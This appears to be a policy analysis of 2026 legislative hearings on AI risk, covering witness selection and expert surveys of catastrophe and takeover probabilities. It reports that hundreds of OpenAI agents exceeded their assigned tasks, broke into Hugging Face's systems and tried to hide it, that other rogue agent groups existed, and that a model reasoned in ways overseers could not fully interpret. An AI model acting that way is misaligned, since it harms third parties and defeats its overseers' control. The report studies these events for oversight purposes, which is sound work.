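In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Kokotajlo later told the Senate that the agents had gone beyond the tasks OpenAI assigned them.

Legislators acted on the breach faster than they usually act on forecasts. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, according to a letter from House members to OpenAI that the Office of Rep. Casar published. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills that lawmakers had proposed by 23 July. One would let federal authorities halt AI models. The other, from six House members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent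 security audits. Coxon published his warning about extinction almost seven weeks later.

On 10 September Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach and called its leaders' decisions "reckless". *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he used the recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. The warnings, which were easier to take seriously after an actual breach, made the breach seem like more than an ordinary hack.

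### Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing

Hawley told the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it." The day before, he had announced plans for legislation to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Liability is easier to discuss after harm has occurred. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* quotes Ohm, a law professor, as saying the Hugging Face attack provided "a concrete example of what many have long anticipated". He could then use the attack to explain where each existing law might fall short. Criminal laws on hacking, for example, often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply when no person decided to hack anyone. Senators would have had more reason to ignore the same argument about a hypothetical attack.

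Painter runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the incident. According to his figures, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a security test. Roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged messages with each other, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, described the group as about a thousand strong. The two men's numbers differ a little, perhaps because they were counting different things, but anyone with OpenAI's records could check them, which would not be possible with two forecasts for 2030.

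Kokotajlo drew two conclusions from the incident, and the first is much better supported. He said the agents had apparently gone through some alignment training and had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of it. If so, those scores did not predict the agents' behavior, and legislators should be slow to accept a company's good test results as proof of safety. He also feared that if the same thing happened in a year or two with far more capable systems, people might not notice until it was too late. That forecast may be right, but the incident supports only its premise that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them and try to hide it.

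Hobbhahn, whose organisation studies deception by AI models, called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and said people might not be so lucky next time. A warning shot implies that something worse is coming, which no number of small incidents can establish. Hawley, more cautiously, said he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction but was deeply concerned about the cyberattacks. A senator could support Hawley's liability bill while thinking extinction very unlikely.

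Senators also cannot judge from one case how often such incidents happen. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many of them. Kokotajlo said there had been several rogue groups of agents, including at least one that seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that METR was allowed to investigate only one incident, with six days on the premises. The incident gave witnesses firmer evidence than a forecast, but OpenAI had decided how much of it they could examine. Painter asked for more public disclosure, and House members had complained in their letter that the company had still not released the relevant logs.

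Witnesses' forecasts about severe risk were mostly about steps towards it. Hobbhahn said that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and Kokotajlo gave even odds of something similar by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo called the companies' plan to put AIs in charge of building later AIs "a recipe for disaster", but in his five-minute statement he didn't say how likely the disaster was. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in a way that was not fully understandable. Citing something that has already happened is probably the most persuasive way for a witness to answer a question about the future of AI.

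Gaudette, who works for Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems, gave the least alarming testimony. He said AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack these systems but was making attacks faster and easier. He described one on a Mexican water utility that failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

The panel had less to offer on the objection that several senators cared about most. Joni Ernst and Rick Scott, both Republicans, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, feared that slowing American companies would help China. Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Any of them might have been right, but none of the five witnesses specialized in China, so the senators were largely trading opinions.

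### Altman's absence

Hawley said he had invited Altman and Altman had declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing. That is short notice for a chief executive and may fully explain why Altman declined. The spokesperson also said the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers. OpenAI was therefore giving legislators its account of AI safety in private, where Painter and Kokotajlo could not reply, but was absent when senators questioned them in public.

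In 1977 Senator Stevenson could question the scientists who had used the uncertified plasmid about the events step by step. Hawley had a good outside investigator and a former employee who had left two years earlier. Neither could say what OpenAI's leaders knew or decided during the breach, and those were the facts most relevant to a bill on reckless design. Hawley also accused AI companies of wanting to write all the regulations themselves, but no company representative was there to answer him.

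### What New York's subpoenas changed

*'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) describes how New York's council got company witnesses by threatening to subpoena them. Between 15 and 17 September, Menin wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asking them to take part in a hearing. Meta agreed. Google and Anthropic had declined by the deadline, Friday 25 September. Menin then authorised subpoenas for every company except Meta, to be served from 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI and Google agreed on Sunday, and Anthropic followed late that night. SpaceXAI had not replied, so Menin subpoenaed it.

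OpenAI agreed to testify in New York two days after it received Hawley's invitation, which Altman turned down. The two requests weren't fully comparable, because Hawley wanted Altman himself and the council accepted policy staff. Still, the threat clearly mattered for at least Google and Anthropic, since both had refused and then changed their minds within a weekend.

A month earlier, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) had noted that Menin had not issued a subpoena in eight months as speaker. One reason to hold back is that a recipient may fight a subpoena in court and win, which would weaken later ones. Alex Camarda, a policy adviser at the group Reinvent Albany, told the magazine that threatening a subpoena can be more useful than issuing one. The threat was enough for three of the four companies that Menin threatened.

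SpaceXAI stayed away on 5 October despite the threat, and Menin said she would go to court. The company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager for government affairs, to a follow-up hearing on 16 October. Devin Kim, a former employee who says the company fired him after he raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok, also testified. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reports his testimony that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training. Castillo Madrid testified under oath that she was unaware of his dismissal and of the concerns he had raised.

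A subpoena can therefore bring a company to a hearing without bringing the people who know the answers. The council might have learned more by naming the head of safety in the subpoena, or by demanding staffing records to check Kim's figure. Castillo Madrid's answer was still more useful than silence, because it is a statement of fact under oath, and an email showing that she knew about Kim would have legal consequences.

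The council also subpoenaed two individuals, Kokotajlo and Turner, who both testified remotely. Kokotajlo had spoken to the Senate five days earlier, so he was evidently willing to testify. A subpoena can still help a willing witness, because it lets a former employee tell an old employer that testifying was mandatory. That may be why the council used one, but this is a guess. Coxon came in person without a subpoena.

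### "More likely than not" and "roughly one in three"

Coxon told the council that "on the current path" he thought humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". He put the chance of losing control above 50 per cent, but he did not say how often that would lead to extinction. If he thought it would do so one time in ten, his chance of extinction could be little more than 5 per cent, and if he thought it nearly always would, the figure would be above 50. He also set no date, and his estimate might fall a long way if governments acted, because it assumed "the current path".

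*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) and *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) both report that Turner puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Neither article makes clear whether he gave the council that figure or had given it elsewhere. His estimate may not be comparable with Coxon's, which sounds much higher, because a takeover may be a narrower event than a loss of control and the two men may have assumed different things about what governments would do.

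Nobody gave a probability of catastrophe at the May or July 2023 Senate hearings, and Schumer asked for one only in private. Coxon's answer shows that an expert will sometimes give one in public, but he no longer worked for an AI company. Policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst case. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that they told the council their systems were already improving people's lives and that they were firmly focused on safety.

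The companies' answer may have been honest. Maxine Singer was right when she told Congress in 1977 that scientists could not state the probability of the hazards they had imagined. But a company whose staff can't give a number might privately think the risk is close to zero or close to Coxon's figure, and the council could not tell which. Members could have asked whether anyone at the company had ever made an internal estimate, and demanded it if so. A witness under oath could have answered by saying whether they knew of such a document.

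The former employees' accounts of what they had seen were more useful than their predictions. Coxon said that AI wrote most of the code at these companies and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". Turner said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. He said Google signed the deal while two senior policy staff were still supposed to be reviewing them. Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to find out about the Hugging Face breach. The companies could confirm or deny all of this, and three of them had staff testifying at the same hearing.

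The New York City Council hearing was unusual in putting former employees and their old companies before the same legislators on the same day. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reports that the city presented it as the first of its kind in the nation and the world. That overstates its novelty, since Altman and Amodei had both answered senators' questions in public in 2023.

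### How much the choice of panel mattered

Shelton knew about warehouse robots and Muro about regional economies, so a senator who asked the March panel how likely people were to lose control of AI would probably have received a guess or no answer. A senator who asked at Hawley's hearing whether AI was helping radiologists would have done no better. Members can ask whatever they like, but they tend to ask what the witnesses can answer, and the hearing's title also influences their questions.

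Later events explain some of the difference between March and the autumn. Budd held his hearing before the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation, and he might have chosen different witnesses after them. But worried experts were already available in March. Bengio and Russell had warned the Senate in 2023, and Budd could have invited either of them, or a sceptic to argue that the warnings were hype.

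The two autumn hearings make a fairer comparison because they were only five days apart. Senators had a detailed account of the breach from Painter and a lawyer's view of who should pay, while members in New York had testimony from the companies and Coxon's estimate. Little changed in AI in those five days, so most of the difference in what they were told probably came from who testified and what the members wanted to know.

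The two Senate panels also differ from the pattern Ban and colleagues found, in which researchers make up a somewhat larger share of witnesses when a committee has no bill to consider. Three of the four witnesses at Budd's exploratory hearing came from industry. Hawley had announced a bill the day before his hearing, where three of the five witnesses came from research groups and a fourth from a law school. Two hearings cannot overturn a result based on 31,000, but they show that a chair can pick researchers to build support for a bill, and can call mostly industry witnesses to an exploratory hearing.

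None of the three panels included a sceptic like Andrew Ng, who would have had to defend his view against Kokotajlo or Coxon. The March witnesses had no reason to discuss catastrophe, Hawley's witnesses mostly agreed that AI would outgrow its developers' control, and the companies in New York gave no estimate to dispute. The worried side also looked a little larger than it was because Kokotajlo made much the same case at both autumn hearings, including the line that safety fixes are "duct tape that will fall off later". A count of warnings across the two transcripts could therefore include his twice.

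## How testimony on AI compares with surveys of experts

Witnesses at the three hearings of 2026 gave few probability estimates, all from people someone had chosen to invite. In a survey, many experts answer the same question, so the results can show whether a witness's view is common or rare. But quoting a survey figure without the wording of the question can mislead a committee as badly as an unbalanced panel of witnesses.

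### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figures are now dated. They come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. In one question, the researchers were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent.

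The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave large figures. At least half the answers were 5 per cent or lower, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27 per cent to produce a mean of 16.2 per cent.

Another question asked researchers to suppose that AI outperformed humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, reports that 38 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the share ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent across the survey's different wordings. A witness could therefore truthfully say that the typical researcher put the risk at 5 per cent, or that up to about half of researchers put it at 10 per cent or more.

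Researchers still use the survey as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the survey's results with answers from 241 language models. Those answers probably reflected published polls, among other things, so a congressional aide who asks a chatbot for the odds will not get an independent opinion.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

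The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a repeated survey that began in 2025 with more than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) also take part. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, respondents were asked about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

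In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimate was 2 per cent for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030.

The same experts thought a smaller disaster was likely. Their median estimate was a 62 per cent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens at all, they gave a one-in-four chance that it will be by 2031. Multiplying the two figures gives very roughly 16 per cent by 2031. An estimate like this would at least give members a specific figure to debate if they take up the AI lobbyists' draft bill, which depends on whether a similar harm is "imminent".

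In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, and between rounds they see each other's anonymous answers and reasons so that they can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run from September to November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, the experts rated those they knew about by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030, if nobody added new safeguards, was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest, 21.5 per cent, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

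These results look far more alarming than the panel's, but the study defined catastrophe much more broadly. Its definition covered more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to privacy or democracy. The panel's threshold for deaths was a tenth of the world's people, or about 800 million, which is some 800 times higher. The broader definition probably explains why the estimated chance of catastrophe from false information was 12.8 per cent, even though false information seldom kills people in large numbers.

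Combining the probabilities of the 18 risks would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap and would tend to occur together. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent, but Saeri and colleagues warn readers against this inference. They describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than real-world frequencies. A busy legislator will probably read only the public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which is blunter. Its headline is that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability" of catastrophic outcomes.

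Another survey covered people closer to the audience for testimony than to its source. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers, surveyed between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most had served in government, including some in Congress. About a quarter (26 per cent) saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Yet their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, so many of them evidently think people could lose control of AI without dying out.

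| Survey | Who answered | Event | By when | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts on a standing panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Rapid or slow progress by 2030 | Median 10% if rapid, 2% if slow |
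| Saeri and colleagues | 34 to 163 experts per risk | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 US national security practitioners | Over 10 million deaths | 2050 | None | 26% of people said 10% or more |

### Why the figures cannot be pooled

An average of these results would be meaningless because each survey asked about a different event, mostly with a different deadline, and some report means while others report medians.

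The same experts can give very different answers about the same kind of event when the dates and assumptions change. On the standing panel, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030 if progress is slow, 1 per cent by 2030 if it is rapid, and 10 per cent by 2100 if it is rapid. The largest of these estimates is 125 times the smallest.

The choice of people matters too. The national security practitioners' median guess for the arrival of AGI-like systems was 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median year for its experts, assuming AGI arrives this century. But the institute set a stricter test for AGI. AI had to outperform strong professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and most of the panel had to agree that it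 had. Nobody can tell how much of the 18-year gap comes from the different people and how much from the different tests.

A legislator who wants one catastrophe figure from the panel also needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The panel's survey asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality, and the average expert predicted 23 per cent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. After readers pointed out the difference, the institute changed the text to match the survey question.

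The two statements can mean very different things. An expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but also that 23 per cent of the panel will call it rapid. That expert would answer 23 per cent while believing that rapid progress has no chance. Multiplying the original 23 per cent by the panel's catastrophe figures would therefore give a meaningless result. Anyone who had already copied the original statement into a briefing memo would still have the wrong version.

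The national security survey's results were also overstated, both in the report and at its launch. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers on both how likely a catastrophe was and how much risk society should accept. Of these 56, 25 put the risk above their own limit and 9 put it in the same range, so 61 per cent were "at or above" the limit. The foreword calls this "a majority of respondents", although 34 people are only 31 per cent of all respondents. Elsewhere the report states that most experts think the risk already exceeds their limit, but only 25 of the 56 gave answers showing this. At the launch, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the lead author said respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although their median estimate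 of the probability was 33 per cent.

### Four witnesses drawn from a hat

Suppose that 38 per cent of experts are worried, meaning that they put the risk at 10 per cent or more, as on the 2023 question. If a committee drew four witnesses at random from a large field, it would have about a 15 per cent chance of getting no worried experts (0.62 to the fourth power) and about a 2 per cent chance of getting only worried ones (0.38 to the fourth power). It would get an even split about 33 per cent of the time, which would make the worried side look somewhat larger than it is.

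Staff don't choose experts at random. They may know more people on one side, or one side may answer emails faster. The table shows what happens if each worried expert is twice as likely as each calm one to end up on the panel, and the reverse.

| Worried witnesses out of four | Random choice | Worried experts twice as likely | Calm experts twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 4% | 34% |
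| One | 36% | 20% | 42% |
| Two | 33% | 37% | 19% |
| Three | 14% | 30% | 4% |
| Four | 2% | 9% | Under 1% |

Even this mild tilt makes a panel of only worried witnesses more than four times as common. With the opposite tilt, members hear from no worried witness about a third of the time.

A chair who wants a biased panel can choose one deliberately. In a field of 1,000 experts, 380 would be worried and 620 calm, so either group could fill any panel. The chair can also choose witnesses with extreme views. Two witnesses whose estimates are 1 per cent and two whose estimates are 80 per cent would average 40.5 per cent, two and a half times the 2023 mean.

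### Where the witnesses fall

Experts have given few probabilities of catastrophe in public testimony, so this comparison also uses written statements and interviews. Coxon's "more likely than not" for losing control of AI is above the national security practitioners' median of 33 per cent, but it is not an outlier, since the middle half of their answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Turner's "roughly one in three" for an AI takeover is close to the median. The comparison is rough because the practitioners estimated the risk over ten years and Coxon set no date.

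Coxon also warned of extinction, which worried the practitioners much less. The survey suggests that many informed people disagree about whether losing control of AI would lead to extinction, and members could have asked Coxon about this directly.

Several people who have advised senators have elsewhere given higher risk estimates than most researchers gave in 2023. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Bengio as putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent in 2023, and Amodei as putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent. All three would meet the 10 per cent test for being worried, if they had the same event in mind.

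The three witnesses at the Senate hearing of July 2023 were Bengio, Amodei and Russell. Russell later declined to give Schumer a p(doom), but his testimony suggests that he shares the other two's worry. Three experts drawn at random would all be worried only about 5 per cent of the time. The subcommittee had good reason to call people who had studied the danger, but senators could infer little from the witnesses' agreement about how much the rest of the field agreed.

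At the other extreme, Ng's estimate of one in ten million is 200,000 times lower than the panel's 2 per cent for slow progress, partly because he was estimating the chance that everyone dies and the panel the chance that a tenth of humanity does. The 2023 median of 5 per cent doesn't show how many researchers would agree with Ng, because answers of zero and 4 per cent both fall below it.

The choice of witness probably matters most when the audience is new to the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on why advanced AI could kill everyone, then took questions from a moderator and the audience. Kestin and Soares compared the answers that each of 89 people gave before and after the event, which lasted about an hour. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it.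 Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

Soares studied the effect of his own talk on people who had chosen to attend. Their median estimate before the talk was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among researchers on a similar question. Still, Senator Sanders's private briefing also lasted an hour, and none of its three speakers was a sceptic. If senators respond as the Harvard newcomers did, those who knew least about AI would have been the most likely to leave more worried.

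### Counting climate witnesses

Ban and colleagues recorded witnesses' employers but not their opinions. A study of climate testimony, McCright and Dunlap's *Defeating Kyoto* (2003), separated sceptics from other natural scientists. It covered all 287 testimonies at 37 major congressional hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997. Five prominent sceptics of mainstream climate science gave 13 of them. Other natural scientists, not counting administrators and those who spoke for industry or environmental groups, gave 80.

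In 1992 these other scientists gave 34 testimonies and the sceptics gave two. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, the two groups testified roughly equally often. McCright and Dunlap argue that the new majority gave conservative think tanks, which had close ties to the sceptics, an opportunity that they used well.

The equality is based on small numbers, because the sceptics testified only six times from 1995 to 1997. They had testified seven times in the previous five years, so their rate rose from 1.4 to 2 a year. Committees also heard far fewer of the other scientists, and only one in 1997, which was the larger change. A committee can make a minority look bigger just by inviting fewer people from the majority.

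Members of Congress sometimes preferred a witness to the wider literature. At a 1995 hearing on the ozone layer, a colleague asked Representative John Doolittle, a California Republican, which peer-reviewed work supported his doubts. Doolittle named Fred Singer, a sceptic who was testifying that day, and said he would not get involved in "mumbo-jumbo" about peer review. AIP reported that in 2011 Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the witnesses at a climate hearing included a marketing professor and an economist.

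A larger study, *Scientists’ views and positions on global warming and climate change* (Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues, 2015), is more reassuring. It coded 1,350 testimonies from 1969 to 2007 and concludes that Congress heard roughly what climate scientists believed. Scientists who took a position on whether warming was happening gave 446 of the testimonies, and in 86 per cent of those they said it was. Even under Republican majorities, about 75 per cent of the scientists who took a position said that warming was real and that people were contributing to it.

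Both studies can be right, because a record of 39 years can reflect scientific opinion fairly well even if the hearings of a few years do not. A member who joined Congress in 1995 would have sat through only the later hearings.

Climate scientists broadly agreed that the planet was warming, so researchers could compare witnesses' views with that consensus. AI experts do not agree on how likely catastrophe is, so researchers doing a similar count for AI would have to check whether witnesses' estimates varied as widely as those in a survey of experts.

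### Objections to surveys

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its risks. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 of their invitations, and only 163 of the recipients (20 per cent) took part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had a higher response rate, with 111 responses to 350 invitations, but they recruited through professional networks and had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

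A low response rate leaves many experts' views unknown. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 experts, 200 answer, and 76 of those put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The share among those who answered is 38 per cent. Among all 1,000 it could be anything from 7.6 per cent, if none of the other 800 agree, to 87.6 per cent, if all of them do. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but the survey results can't rule it out. The problem is worse for witness lists, because nobody publishes how many people declined to testify or what they thought.

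It is also unclear who counts as an expert on an event that has never happened. Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, but on the standing panel, superforecasters put the chance of the smaller AI disaster by 2050 at 70 per cent, while experts put it at 62 per cent.

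Forecasters have not done especially well on AI so far either. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters predicted. In spring 2026, the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. If experts underestimate how fast AI improves, they may also underestimate the risk, though faster progress could bring better defences too.

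Arguments also matter more than the number of experts on each side. If one expert has found a real flaw in an argument, it makes little difference how many others missed it. Gorbach's letter about the 1977 Falmouth workshop left out Levin and Goldstein's worry about wild strains, and a survey of the workshop that reported only the median answer would have left it out too.

Publishing the whole spread of answers helps, but a list of single figures doesn't show how sure each expert is. Murphy and colleagues found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who answers 5 per cent may be quite sure of it or may think that anything from 0 to 40 per cent is defensible.

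### Using surveys in hearings

The simplest remedy is for staff to add survey results to the printed hearing record, which already includes letters and reports. This would do little good if chairs chose surveys as selectively as they choose witnesses. "Eighteen of 24 risks" and "2 per cent by 2100" are both accurate, and a chair could use either to suggest what experts think. To avoid this, the Congressional Research Service could prepare a page covering several surveys, with the full wording of each question, the number of respondents and the spread of their answers.

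Members could also put a survey's exact question to every witness. Brad Sherman did something similar in 2003, when he asked four witnesses for a date. A senator might ask how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. Members could then compare the answers with each other and with the survey panel's 10 per cent, and ask any witness whose answer was far from that figure to explain why. Some witnesses would refuse to answer, but their refusal would be on the record.

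Surveys can also help a committee choose what to debate. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and push governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. A committee could invite one expert from each side and ask whether the response to the Hugging Face breach supports the optimists.

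Before a vote, members most need to know how much a bill would reduce the danger. Saeri and colleagues came close to asking this when they had experts rate every risk a second time, assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 to about 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, and from about 17 to 7 per cent for competition between developers. The study left the precautions vague, so each expert may have imagined a different policy. The study's three rounds took about three months. GAO could run the same exercise with the text of an actual bill, such as Hawley's proposed liability law, and give members the results before they vote.
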